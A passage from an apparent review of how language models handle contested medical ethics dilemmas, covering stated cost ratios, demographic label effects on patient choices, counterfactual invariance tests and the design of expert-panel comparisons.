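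A target of this kind describes the preferred option, not how much a person cares about each value. If the target for care is 0.5, the program prefers an option that scores 0.5 to one that scores 0.9, other things being equal. But a doctor who gives care only moderate weight would still rather do more good than less. The value profiles that Chandak and colleagues inferred from physicians' choices avoid this problem because they are weights, not preferred levels.

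### Stating how bad each mistake would be

A value can also take the form of a trade-off between two mistakes. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), Yamin, Kelly and colleagues used this approach on emergency triage, where a model can miss an emergency or send someone to hospital unnecessarily. They told models in ordinary language how many times worse one mistake was than the other. Someone who wants to minimise the total cost should refer a patient when the probability of an emergency exceeds

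threshold = cost of unnecessary referral / (cost of unnecessary referral + cost of missed emergency)

If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. In the psychiatric case, a 5% threshold means treating a missed danger as 19 times as bad as a needless hold, and a 20% threshold means treating it as 4 times as bad.

In one conversation, Yamin and colleagues asked each model for the probability of an emergency, and in another they asked it for a recommendation. They then worked out which cost ratio best explained the model's recommendations, given its own probabilities. This separates the model's values from its factual estimates, so a model that overestimates every risk can still follow the requested ratio. The test also doesn't need a list of correct answers.

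They tested seven ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1, on 1,248 versions of clinician-written cases. GPT-5.4 followed the requested ratios closely, even with minimal reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction but by less than requested, especially at the extremes. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models followed the ratios well with reasoning but hardly moved without it. When the prompt stated no ratio, the models still applied an implicit one, which varied considerably between models and between reasoning settings.

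This is the best evidence that current models can follow a stated value with some precision. It also suggests why telling a medical model to be a "cautious" physician worked so poorly in the triage study by Abdullahi and colleagues. Unlike a cost ratio, the word "cautious" doesn't specify which mistake to avoid. The two studies used different models, so the wording may not explain the whole difference in results.

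Most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, so a model can apply the requested ratio correctly and still refer the wrong number of patients. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital could review a sample of its own cases, find the threshold that best achieves the trade-off it wants, and apply that threshold to the model's probabilities.

### Training a model toward a moral theory

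Training can build a value into a model, so that it doesn't have to be stated in every prompt. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, trained versions of Mistral 7B on four written constitutions. One was consequentialist (judging acts by their results), one was deontological (based on rules that bind whatever the results), one was based on virtue ethics, and one was based on the idea that an AI should be subordinate to humans. The paper's "ethical personas" are moral outlooks, with no age, income or other social characteristics.

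For each constitution, a larger model rewrote replies to harmful requests, such as a question about the best time to rob a shop, to follow that constitution's principles. Del Pinal and colleagues trained Mistral on 500 of these replies and 500 ordinary helpful ones. They then tested whether it endorsed statements typical of each outlook, using 360 statements in total.

The consequentialist version agreed more with utilitarian statements and less with deontological ones, and the deontological version did the opposite. This largely held even when the rewritten replies all concerned harassment or all concerned illegal acts, so the models had learned more than how to refuse particular requests. The virtue version endorsed virtue ethics, but so did Mistral before this training. Results for the subordinate version were less clear, partly because it hedged many of its answers.

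A model may endorse a theory without applying it. For example, it may agree that rules matter more than results and still break a triage protocol to save an extra patient. People who share a theory may also disagree about a case. The study has no human answers to compare with the model's, so it can't show whether the consequentialist model decides as consequentialists do.

### Following a value or predicting a clinician?

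The main limit of the triage dataset is that Hu and colleagues designed its labels to be obvious to people. When a model told to reward moral merit helps the person who tried to stop a thief, it has understood a definition and followed an instruction. That is a form of steerable pluralism, but it is not evidence that the model would decide as any particular expert would. Predicting an expert's decision would require knowing how strongly they hold each value, how they judge the facts, and which values they think the case involves. The physicians who labelled Chandak and colleagues' dilemmas often disagreed about which values were involved.

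Even labels that were meant to be obvious can be debatable. In one scenario, six soldiers are wounded, and a doctor has an inexperienced assistant. The doctor can treat three patients and leave three to the assistant, or the two can treat all six together. The dataset labels splitting the patients as high risk aversion. Suppose each patient has a 50% chance of survival if the two work together, while splitting gives three patients a 90% chance and three a 10% chance. Three survive on average either way, but the number of survivors varies less with the split (a standard deviation of 0.7 instead of 1.2, if the outcomes are independent). The label fits the definition of risk aversion, but a cautious doctor might well refuse to leave three patients with so little chance of survival.

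Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave models the harder task of matching one clinician, Kohane himself. For each of 200 pairs of simulated patients, he decided who should get the earlier appointment. GPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the same pairs three times each, before and after reading 100 other decisions by a clinician. Their initial agreement with him was low, with kappas of 0.17, 0.23 and 0.17 respectively. After the examples, GPT-4o rose to 0.26 (about 63% agreement if both options were equally common), while Gemini fell to 0.14 and Claude to 0.05.

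These models are now old, and a newer one might learn more from the examples. There is also no second set of answers from Kohane to show how often he would repeat his own choices, so the highest agreement a model could reach is unknown.

The models agreed less with Kohane's own decisions when he told them to maximise quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines length of life with health. GPT-4o's kappa fell to 0.09 and Claude's to 0.02. Stating a clear, respectable medical value can therefore move a model away from a particular doctor. The result does not show that stated values fail in general, because Kohane had not used this rule himself. He notes that seeing a patient a day earlier would hardly change the number of life years.

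To summarise such changes, Kohane proposes the Alignment Compliance Index:

ACI = (C after − C before) + λ (P after − P before)

C is the model's average agreement with the clinician, P is its average agreement with itself across runs, and λ sets how much P counts. With λ at 1 and agreement measured by kappa, GPT-4o's index was 0.42 with the 100 examples, because it agreed more with both the clinician and itself.

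An index that adds fidelity and repeatability can hide a loss of fidelity. The life-years rule reduced GPT-4o's agreement with the clinician, Kohane, by 0.08, but it raised the model's agreement with itself from −0.14 to 1.00. The resulting index was 1.07, the highest in the study.

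## What happens when the demographic details describe the patient?

It may be legitimate for a model to hold the psychiatric patient when a prompt stresses safety and discharge her when it stresses liberty, because psychiatrists with those priorities could defend either decision. Suppose instead that the priorities stay fixed, but the model holds her when the case describes her as a cleaner and discharges her when it describes her as a lawyer. Her job doesn't change how much danger she is in or what she wants. Justice requires clinicians to treat patients with the same needs alike, so anyone who defends both decisions has to explain why her job should count.

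Some personal details deserve weight because they are medically relevant or indicate what the patient wants or can afford. A 90-year-old is often less likely than a 60-year-old to survive major surgery, and a surgeon who takes this into account is responding to prognosis. A Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds, and a doctor who respects the refusal is responding to the patient's wishes. Mugu and colleagues note that autonomy often takes precedence when the four principles conflict. Income can also matter to a treatment plan, since a drug that the patient can't afford won't help.

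In each of these cases, the detail stands in for something the doctor could find out directly. If tests show that the 90-year-old would do as well as the 60-year-old, prognosis is no longer a reason to favour the younger patient. If the Jehovah's Witness says she accepts blood, her religion is no reason to withhold it. A doctor can nearly always learn more about a patient's need, prognosis or wishes from an examination or a conversation than from the patient's race or social status.

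### Whom did the labels describe?

*Socio-Demographic Modifiers Shape Large Language Models' Ethical Decisions* (Sorin, Korfiatis and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of social labels in medical ethics dilemmas. It tested nine open models on 100 clinical scenarios, each a yes-or-no choice between two ethical principles. Each scenario was run ten times per model without a label and with each of 53 labels, for a total of 492,480 prompts. All nine models changed some of their answers when a label was present. High-income labels led to more utilitarian choices and fewer that favoured beneficence or nonmaleficence, while labels for marginalised groups led to more choices that favoured autonomy.

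In a study this large, the size of the shifts matters more than their statistical significance. In an earlier version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Bias in Large Language Models Alters Ethical Decision-Making in Healthcare*, utilitarian choices ranged from 6.7% of answers with the label "Black Transgender woman (she/her)" to 17.0% with "Billionaires". The effect may be larger than these figures suggest, because a model could choose the utilitarian option only in scenarios that offered one. If the five principles were spread evenly, two in five scenarios would offer it, and the rates in those scenarios would be about 17% and 43%.

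A later paper, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), cites Sorin and colleagues' study as research on the demographic persona a model is asked to represent. The study's abstract doesn't state whom the labels describe, but its wording fits patients better. It calls the shifts "not clinically justified" and a risk to equitable care, which would be an odd complaint about personas because a model playing a billionaire is supposed to answer as one would.

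Five of the researchers listed in Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* for an audit of emergency care also worked on the ethics study. In that audit, similar labels clearly described the patients. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the audit gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 social variations with the clinical facts unchanged. The models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients, and advanced imaging more often for high-income patients.

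If the labels in the ethics study describe patients, as seems likely, the shifts are a warning about unequal treatment, but they don't show who would gain or lose. If a model favours autonomy more often for marginalised patients, it could be respecting their wishes or doing less to protect them.

### Choosing between two equally sick patients

*Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* (Gandhi and Balas, 2026) shows much more clearly who gains. In October 2025, Gandhi and Balas asked a GPT-5 model (OpenAI's gpt-5-chat-latest) to choose which of two patients should receive a scarce resource. The resources in the seven scenarios included an expedited specialist appointment, a place in a home monitoring programme and a financial support package from a hospital foundation. The instructions stated that both patients had the same clinical need, prognosis and expected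 benefit.

The patients differed in age, gender, race, appearance, occupation, public profile, donations to the hospital and connections to its leaders. These details combine to give 8,748 different patients. Gandhi and Balas paired them at random in each scenario and redrew any pair that differed in only one detail. This pairing produced 30,618 choices. They estimated the effect of each detail with a logistic regression that accounted for the other patient's details and the order in which the two appeared.

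In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the description raised the odds of selection. The last column shows how many percentage points the description moved the chance of selection from 50%, averaged over both orders.

| Patient's description | Compared with | Odds ratio | Change in chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | White | 16.48 | +30.7 |
| Black | White | 8.07 | +16.3 |
| Asian | White | 4.83 | +12.8 |
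| Non-binary | Man | 3.72 | +10.0 |
| Woman | Man | 2.35 | +6.8 |
| Disheveled | Casually dressed | 1.93 | +3.8 |
| Aged 30 | Aged 60 | 1.06 | +0.4 |
| Professionally dressed | Casually dressed | 0.80 | −1.7 |
| Unemployed | Hourly service worker | 0.68 | −2.6 |
| Small regular donor | Non-donor | 0.71 | −2.8 |
| Locally known | Unknown to the public | 0.46 | −5.8 |
| Knows someone at the hospital | No connection | 0.45 | −6.8 |
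| Aged 90 | Aged 60 | 0.23 | −8.9 |
| Large public following | Unknown to the public | 0.15 | −16.1 |
| Major donor | Non-donor | 0.09 | −18.0 |
| Friend of a hospital leader | No connection | 0.12 | −19.4 |
| High-status job | Hourly service worker | 0.06 | −19.5 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between 30 and 60. On its own, an odds ratio of 16.48 would raise an even chance of being chosen to 94%, but an Indigenous patient's chance against a White patient rose only to 80.7%. The main reason is probably that the model strongly favoured whichever patient came first. It chose Patient A in 76.6% of all comparisons, so the order often determined the choice regardless of the descriptions.

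These preferences are the reverse of what often happens in hospitals, where wealth and connections can bring faster or better access. Gandhi and Balas suggest that training against discrimination could plausibly have produced them, but they can't separate this from other causes. The model also ranked unemployed patients below hourly workers and 90-year-olds below 60-year-olds, so it wasn't simply favouring the disadvantaged. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, however, reports that models subtly gave lower priority to patients of low socioeconomic status when they had to rank patients against one another.

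The penalty for a high-status job was largest in the scenario about the hospital foundation's money, with an odds ratio of 0.014. Occupation is arguably relevant there, because the instructions made clinical need equal but did not mention financial need, and an investment banker probably needs the money less than a cleaner does. Financial need can't explain the whole pattern, because a high-status job also lowered the odds in the other six scenarios.

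The age effect is harder to judge. A model might penalise a 90-year-old because older patients usually have a worse prognosis, but the instructions ruled that out. Some ethicists would still favour the younger patient on the "fair innings" view, which gives priority to people who have had less chance to live through the stages of life. Egalitarians generally reject age alone as a reason. The fair-innings view also fits the results poorly, since it would presumably favour a 30-year-old over a 60-year-old too.

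The experiment probably overstates how much these details would matter in practice. The model had to pick one of two patients with the same medical claim without drawing lots, expressing uncertainty or asking a clinician, so almost any detail could act as a tiebreaker. But random variation doesn't explain the results. When Gandhi and Balas ran an identical prompt 30 times in each scenario, 92.9% of the choices matched the model's usual one. The model also gave each patient a priority score out of 100, and the patient it selected had the higher score 95.1% of the time. A clinician who saw only the scores might easily mistake them for a measure of medical urgency.

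### Should patients answer for their own illness?

A patient's past behaviour is neither a demographic characteristic nor a purely clinical fact. Hosseini and colleagues studied its effect by asking models to choose between two patients who need the same kidney. Patient A has no history of unhealthy behaviour, while Patient B drank heavily, smoked or used drugs but has since stopped. They tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for 19 configurations in total. Each configuration acted as a simulated participant in ten separate sessions per condition. The human answers came from an earlier study whose participants were mostly Western and educated, so they represent public opinion rather than the views of transplant physicians.

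On a related set of cases, models and people agreed closely about how responsible Patient B was for the behaviour (average ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5) but disagreed about who should get the kidney. Among the people, 67.6% gave it to Patient A, 3.2% gave it to Patient B and the rest chose at random. Models chose Patient A only 9.4% of the time with extended reasoning and 24.7% without, and random selection was by far their most common choice overall. Models also agreed more strongly than people that a decision based on Patient B's behaviour would be unfair (5.6 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale).

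Hosseini and colleagues call this a judgment-consequence gap. When reasoning models rated Patient B as highly responsible and still chose at random, their written reasoning usually acknowledged the responsibility and then set it aside in favor of equal treatment. That position is coherent, and there is no consensus that the public's preference is right. Still, where people split roughly 68–29–3, most of the models gave nearly the same answer every time. The exceptions didn't reproduce the split either. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose Patient A, and GPT-5.4-mini chose Patient B about 20% of the time.

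The models made more allowance than people did for what Patient B could have known. Models without extended reasoning gave the kidney to Patient A 37.4% of the time when Patient B knew the risks, but only 12.6% of the time when Patient B had no easy way to learn about them. Wrong advice, whether from a person or an AI system, had much the same effect as having no information. People's answers hardly changed with Patient B's knowledge. The models' approach is more lenient toward patients from poorly informed communities, and some would consider that fair while others would consider it irrelevant to who needs the kidney now.

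Smoking can also matter because of prognosis instead of blame. In a version about hip replacement, it had not caused the joint disease but would complicate recovery from surgery. On average, the models chose Patient A in 23% of the hip cases, compared with 16% for kidneys and 12% for lung cancer treatment. Claude Haiku without extended reasoning always chose at random in the other two settings but chose Patient A in 85% of the hip cases. Most models changed much less, and the average difference was not statistically significant, so this is only a hint that some models treat the two reasons differently.

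The lack of a random option may also help explain the large effects that Gandhi and Balas found. Most models chose a random draw when it was available, even though they held one patient responsible for the illness. A GPT-5 model might have done the same if given the option, instead of deciding by race or occupation. This comparison is tentative because Hosseini and colleagues cite an earlier study in a similar setting in which models rarely chose to flip a coin.

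### Changing one detail at a time

To find out whether a patient's description affects a decision, an evaluator can change that description and leave the rest of the case alone. If the detail is irrelevant, the model should be equally likely to give each answer before and after the change, a standard that Gandhi and Balas call counterfactual invariance. For the psychiatric patient, it would require that

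P(hold | case, cleaner) = P(hold | case, lawyer)

Suppose an evaluator runs the case 100 times in each of several versions, with invented results. The original produces 60 holds, and adding that the patient is unemployed produces 75. Some of that rise may come from adding any words at all, so the evaluator also tries a neutral detail, that she came in on a Tuesday, which produces 63. The label's own effect is then about 12 percentage points:

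effect of label = P(hold | case with label) − P(hold | case with neutral detail) = 0.75 − 0.63 = 0.12

The next step is to find out why. The model may be treating unemployment as a sign that nobody at home could keep the patient safe, which would be relevant to the decision. To test this, the evaluator can state in every version that the patient's sister will stay with her all week. If the gap falls to 2 points, the model was probably inferring a lack of support at home, and a clinician could ask about that instead. If the gap stays near 12, support at home doesn't explain it, and the evaluator has to look for another relevant difference. If there is none, the variation is unfair.

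The neutral detail is an important control because it helps show whether demographic differences in models' answers come from the demographics or would follow from any change to the text, a question raised in *The Medium is the Message*. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), four older models and 36 medical students judged cases in which an editing program had swapped or removed the patient's gender or made the patient sound more hesitant or more expressive. Both gender and tone affected the models' recommendations more than the students'. A researcher who tested only gender could therefore have mistaken a general sensitivity to wording for sexism.

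Evaluators can also choose cases where the demographic detail should have little medical relevance. Gourabathina and colleagues removed cases involving pregnancy or conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of Chinese models, used complaints such as headache and cough, which have little or no association with the patient's social characteristics. Choosing such cases makes an unexplained difference easier to call unfair, but it leaves out the cases where fairness is hardest to judge.

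The method fails when a detail can't be changed without changing something else. Xu, Zhu and Yan (2026), in *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, put four non-medical dilemmas to nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in 50,400 trials. In two of the dilemmas, the model chooses whom to help, such as which of three people to rescue from the sea. In the other two, it chooses whom to harm, such as which of three people to hit with a car whose brakes have failed. The people differ in characteristics such as age, race, disability or looks, and the model is given no other information about them.

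Every model showed preferences. Open models tended to favour marginalised groups more strongly, while closed commercial models tended to favour mainstream groups. A preference for the good-looking person would be hard to defend, but when the people in the water are 8, 35 and 70 years old, choosing the child may reflect a reasonable guess about who would drown first. Xu and colleagues did not state that all three were in equal danger, so a preference based on age or disability could be prejudice, a guess about risk or an ethical view about whose life should come first.

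Two labels for nearly the same characteristic can also produce different answers. The 2025 version of *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, which tested only GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found that the models responded differently to "Yellow" and "Asian". "Yellow" is often a slur, so a model might be reacting to the word as much as to the person's race. Researchers can't separate these effects if they use only one label per group.

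Testing characteristics one at a time can also hide effects that depend on a combination. If unemployment raised holds by 12 points for men and lowered them by 12 points for women, the average effect across equal numbers of men and women would be zero. Xu and colleagues found stronger preferences when they combined two characteristics than when they used one. Gandhi and Balas varied all eight characteristics together but estimated only the average effect of each, so their results don't show whether, for example, the penalty for a high-status job is the same for Black and White patients.

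A model that never changed its answer would pass this test, just as it would pass a rewording test, so an evaluator also has to change some details that should matter. One such detail is the patient's ability to make their own decisions, which affects how much weight their refusal deserves. In the rare-disease dilemmas, Zhao and colleagues found that the models' choice of principle depended more on who had the authority to make the final decision than on the patient's age or ability to decide, but the cases did not isolate the effect of any of these factors.

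Removing irrelevant details before giving a case to a model, as Gandhi and Balas suggest, would prevent some unfair variation. This should work well for details about donations or friendship with a hospital leader. But removing a patient's religion or age could also hide their reason for refusing treatment or a real surgical risk, unless the record states these separately.

Invariance is an ethical standard that some people reject. A hospital that takes a prioritarian view, which gives extra weight to the worst off, might favour Indigenous patients to make up for their poorer access to care in the past. Gandhi and Balas accept that such a preference can be defensible, and object mainly to a model applying it when nobody has chosen it or can review it. If a hospital openly adopted this policy, an evaluator would have to check whether the model followed it, and investigate results such as the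 lower ranking of unemployed patients.

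## How should a test of pluralism be designed?

Before running a model, a researcher has to decide which kind of pluralism to test, whose judgments count, how to obtain the model's answers and what result would count as success. Otherwise, two researchers could test the same model on the psychiatric case, reach opposite conclusions and both be right. One might find that the model recommends the hold every time and conclude that it is not pluralistic. The other might ask it how many psychiatrists would discharge the patient, get an accurate estimate and conclude that it is pluralistic.

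### Which claim, and whose judgments?

In their October 2026 review, Wu and Bodhwani arrange the first two choices as a grid, with the three kinds of pluralism as rows and three kinds of human reference as columns. Only 29 of the 70 works they reviewed specified both a kind of pluralism and a reference group of real people. Some of these works belong in more than one cell, so the grid has 38 entries.

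| Kind of pluralism | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

Doctors are hard to place in these columns. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish a role from a demographic group, because a role can carry responsibilities that differ from a person's own preferences. For example, a psychiatrist might hold a patient they would personally prefer to let go. For expert disagreement, the simplest solution is to treat a defined profession, such as psychiatrists in US emergency departments, as the whole population, and the women or recent graduates within it as subgroups.

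Each kind of pluralism needs its own evidence. For Overton pluralism, Wu and Bodhwani pair coverage with validity, the share of a response's positions that people in the reference group support. Suppose psychiatrists defend five positions on a case, and a response lists ten, including four of those five. Its coverage is 80% and its validity is 40%. A researcher who measured only coverage would reward a model for padding its list.

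To test steerable pluralism, the researcher compares the model's answers with and without the persona to the judgments of the group it represents, as Occhipinti and colleagues did for text ratings. The test should include some cases on which the groups agree, since a model that gives different answers for them is relying on a stereotype. To test distributional pluralism, the researcher compares the proportions of answers case by case and checks separately for rare answers.

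Everyone in the reference group should also judge the same cases, which rules out most hospital records. *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) describes the problem. Each oncologist in its data had treated different patients, so a difference between two groups of oncologists might come from their patients rather than from how they make decisions.

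### Three ways to obtain a model's distribution

A researcher can read the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer labels "A" and "B", ask it the question many times and count the answers, or ask it what percentage of people would choose each option. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating the results of these methods as interchangeable, and several experiments show how much the results can differ.

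Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, began by telling models a biased coin's chance of landing heads and asking them to simulate a flip. The probabilities the models assigned to "H" and "T" were often far from the stated chance. When the models wrote out 30 flips in a row or stated the percentages, their answers were much closer to it.

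The researchers then asked models to simulate demographic groups answering opinion surveys and rating their interest in books. The table shows the average total variation distance between the simulated and real answers, where lower is better.

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label probabilities | 0.550 | 0.455 | 0.495 |
| 30 answers in one reply | 0.278 | 0.318 | 0.328 |
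| Stated percentages | 0.229 | 0.291 | 0.244 |

Giving every option the same probability would score 0.363. GPT-4 did worse than that when judged by its label probabilities, but it was among the best models in the study when judged by its stated percentages. The label probabilities did badly partly because they were concentrated on one or two answers. Sampling 30 answers in one reply differs from sampling them in 30 separate conversations, because the model can use its earlier answers to balance the later ones.

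Separate conversations can give even narrower results. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 requests to Llama 3.3 70B for a single travel destination produced two destinations, while one request for the whole distribution produced 35. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions from the two methods was 0.61 to 0.64, depending on the temperature.

Recent models show the same gap. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie et al., 2026) compared simulated respondents with stated distributions on economic games and a personality questionnaire. On five-point questionnaire items, Claude Opus 5's simulated respondents were an average Earth Mover's Distance of 0.73 from the real answers, while its stated distributions were 0.36 away. Stating the distribution did not always help. GPT-4.1 predicted players' next moves in repeated games better through simulated players (6.9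 against 9.6 on a 100-point scale, where lower is better). Centaur-70B, trained on data from psychology experiments, ranked second of 20 models on simulated answers but last of the 17 tested on stated distributions.

Base models may also need a different method from assistants. *SimBench* read label probabilities from base models but asked instruction-tuned models for percentages, after finding that stated percentages were consistently more accurate for the tuned models. This does not make a model's stated probabilities reliable in general. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review that found token probabilities were a better guide than a model's own words to whether its answer was correct, though that finding concerns the model's own accuracy rather than its estimates of how other people answer a survey.

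The right method depends on the claim being tested. Stated percentages measure how well a model can estimate what psychiatrists would do, and repeated conversations measure the advice that patients would receive. A model might estimate that 40% of psychiatrists would discharge the patient and still recommend the hold in every conversation. Label probabilities suit neither purpose well when the model normally writes several paragraphs before deciding, because the probability of "A" as its first word may differ from the probability that it recommends option A at the end. For a simulated panel, Meister and colleagues suggest having the model state the percentages and using an ordinary program to make the random draws.

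### How many experts and how many answers?

A panel's vote is an estimate, and with *n* experts the standard error of a share *p* is

SE = √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

If 14 of 25 physicians vote for an option, the standard error of that share is √(0.56 × 0.44 / 25), or about 10 percentage points. Halving it to 5 points would take about 100 physicians, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the panel's size.

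Comparing subgroups takes many more people. In a panel of 12 women and 13 men, the standard error of the difference between them on one case is about 20 percentage points, so only a gap of roughly 40 points would be distinguishable from chance. An 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 60% against 40% would require about 95 people in each group. Combining characteristics makes the groups smaller still. Only 5 of the 20 datasets in *SimBench* had enough participants for reliable estimates by even one characteristic, and *SimBench* left out combinations such as women aged 30 to 49 for lack of data.

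The model's answers are also a sample. A model that recommends the hold 74% of the time would still recommend it ten times out of ten in about 5% of ten-answer samples (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). By the usual 5% standard, ten identical answers therefore do not rule out a rate of 74%, which is close to the 72% majority in an 18–7 vote. Ruling out every rate below 95% would take 59 identical answers.

Testing many dilemmas is much more informative than testing one. A model with a true rate of 74% on every dilemma would give the same answer all ten times on only two or three of 50 dilemmas. Eleven of the twelve models that Chandak and colleagues tested did so on at least half, so these models are clearly consistent overall, even though their exact rate on any one dilemma is uncertain.

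### What counts as success?

No model can be expected to match a panel perfectly, because a second panel from the same profession wouldn't either. One way to find a realistic target is to split the panel in half at random many times and average the distance between the halves. For the 14–11 vote, halves of 12 and 13 physicians differ by 16 percentage points on average.

This overstates the error to expect from a good model, because both halves of the panel are small and their votes are noisy. A model that matched the profession's true split would miss the full panel's vote by about 8 points on average. The invented model that always recommends the hold misses by 44 points, so it is clearly wrong. But a model that tosses a coin misses by only 6 points, and one that recommends the hold 44% of the time misses by 12. Errors that small can't be distinguished from sampling noise in a single case.

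Huang and colleagues estimated their floor by drawing new samples of the same size from the human answers, with replacement, and measuring how far these fell from the original. On the questionnaire items the floor was 0.26, and Claude Opus 5's stated distributions were fairly close to it, at 0.36. For simulated answers, the best model's error averaged 4.6 times the floor across all tasks.

The other end of the scale is a naive guess. *SimBench* gives a model 0 if it does no better than assigning equal probability to every option and 100 if it matches people's answers exactly. The best of its 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. On ethical dilemmas, however, the equal guess can be hard to beat. When a panel splits 14–11, it is only 6 percentage points off. Including cases with clear answers solves this, because the equal guess is badly wrong on them.

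### Controls for the prompt and the model

The order and labels of the options can produce a convincing but meaningless result. According to *The Average Patient* (2026), a 2024 study found that models' survey answers depended on option order and labels, and were close to random once the researchers adjusted for both. Newer models may be less susceptible, but a test can easily check this by presenting each case equally often in both orders.

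*Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) offers a good template for such controls. The researchers gave every model the same 3,024 choices between physicians, using nine paraphrases of the prompt. They repeated smaller sets of choices with one thing changed. One set had no patient persona in the prompt, another reversed the order of the details on each physician's card, and a third used letter labels to separate a preference for a position from a preference for a letter. They also repeated 108 choices five times to measure random variation. They fixed their hypotheses and rules for excluding data before analysing the main results, so that they could not pick the most favourable analysis after seeing them.

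A test should also include changes to a case that ought to affect the judgment, and people should judge the changed cases too. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) varied the consequences of an act, its emotional weight and how close the people involved were to one another. Models that resembled people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily react to these changes as people did. A model could match a panel's vote on the psychiatric case and still respond very differently from the panel if the patient had a supportive sister at home.

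People and models should be given the same response options. A 14–11 vote might come from 25 physicians with firm views or from 25 who would accept either option, and the two cases call for different advice. Asking each physician whether the other option would also be acceptable distinguishes these cases. Letting models decline to choose, as Chandak and colleagues did in one retest, is less informative unless the physicians can also decline.

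Finally, researchers have to rerun the test whenever the model or its settings change. This takes little extra work because they can reuse the same panel's judgments for years. But once the votes are published, later models may be trained on them, so it makes sense to keep some cases private.

### Could the votes match for different reasons?

A model can reproduce decisions while relying on different features of the cases. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, measured this for two kinds of organisational decision. They fitted one regression to an organisation's past decisions and another to a model's decisions on the same cases, then measured the similarity between the two sets of feature weights. A similarity of 1 means the same relative weights, 0 means unrelated weights and −1 means opposite weights.

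The first set contained 1,000 rulings by the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial, described by 45 features such as delays and access to a lawyer. The similarity between a model's feature weights and the court's ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Models with more similar weights also reached the court's decision more often (a correlation of 0.85), so in this set the decisions indicated the weights well. Telling models in words which features the court weighted heavily raised GPT-5.4-nano's similarity to about 0.70. GPT-5.4-mini had also coded the features from the rulings, which might have favoured it.

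In consumer credit, by contrast, five models matched a German bank's ratings 44% to 54% of the time on a sample where guessing would give 50%. DeepSeek-v3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had similar accuracy, at 52.5% and 48.3%, but DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how differently the models treat applicants. Describing the bank's weights to the models raised the similarity to 0.21 at most.

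A further rise would not obviously have been better. The bank's past decisions gave weight to applicants' sex, marital status and whether they were foreign workers, so a model that copied those decisions faithfully would also copy what may have been discrimination.

Regression weights show which features predict a decision, but those features may not be the decision-maker's reasons. Two psychiatrists could both hold mostly patients who live alone, one because nobody could watch over them and the other out of fear of a lawsuit. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask anyone who claims a model reproduces people's reasons to collect those reasons. In the psychiatric case, each physician could also estimate the risk of serious harm, so that a researcher can tell a disagreement about risk from one about liberty.

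### A direct test

Researchers have often simulated members of the public by their demographics, but nobody has yet tried to simulate the disagreement among physicians. A direct test would have physicians with known characteristics and values judge the same dilemmas as the models. It could work as follows.

1. Recruit about 200 physicians from a defined population, with enough in each group to compare. Record their age, gender, race, income, religion, politics, specialty and workplace.
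2. Measure their values separately, for example by asking how many needless holds they would accept to prevent one death.
3. Have everyone judge the same 80 dilemmas, 60 contested and 20 clear, and repeat ten of them a few weeks later.
4. Use 50 of the dilemmas as each physician's past decisions and hold back the other 30.
5. Ask each model to predict every physician's decisions on the 30 when it receives no persona, the physician's demographics, their stated values or their past decisions.
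6. Repeat the last three conditions with another physician's details as a control.

The control shows how much of any improvement comes from the right details and how much from the variety that any 200 profiles would produce. The repeated dilemmas show how accurate predictions of individual physicians' answers can be. If physicians give the same answer to a repeated dilemma 85% of the time, and are equally consistent on every case, even a model that knew each physician's usual answer would match only about 92% of their recorded answers.

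Past decisions may well predict an expert's choices better than stated values do, since Chandak and colleagues cite evidence that physicians' decisions diverge from the priorities they profess. Those past decisions should probably come from similar dilemmas. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) built personas from people's film reviews, shopping histories and survey answers. On a large US survey, personas based on film reviews had an average total variation distance of 0.169, which was worse than the 0.151 for personas that stated a single demographic characteristic. Personas built from earlier answers to the same survey predicted answers to new questions better as the number of earlier answers grew.

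Searches of preprints found no study that runs this whole comparison, but they did not cover medical journals, so one may exist. The closest is the Dutch panel study by Jia and colleagues, which compared background details with past answers. However, its participants were members of the public answering survey questions, and it did not test stated values separately.

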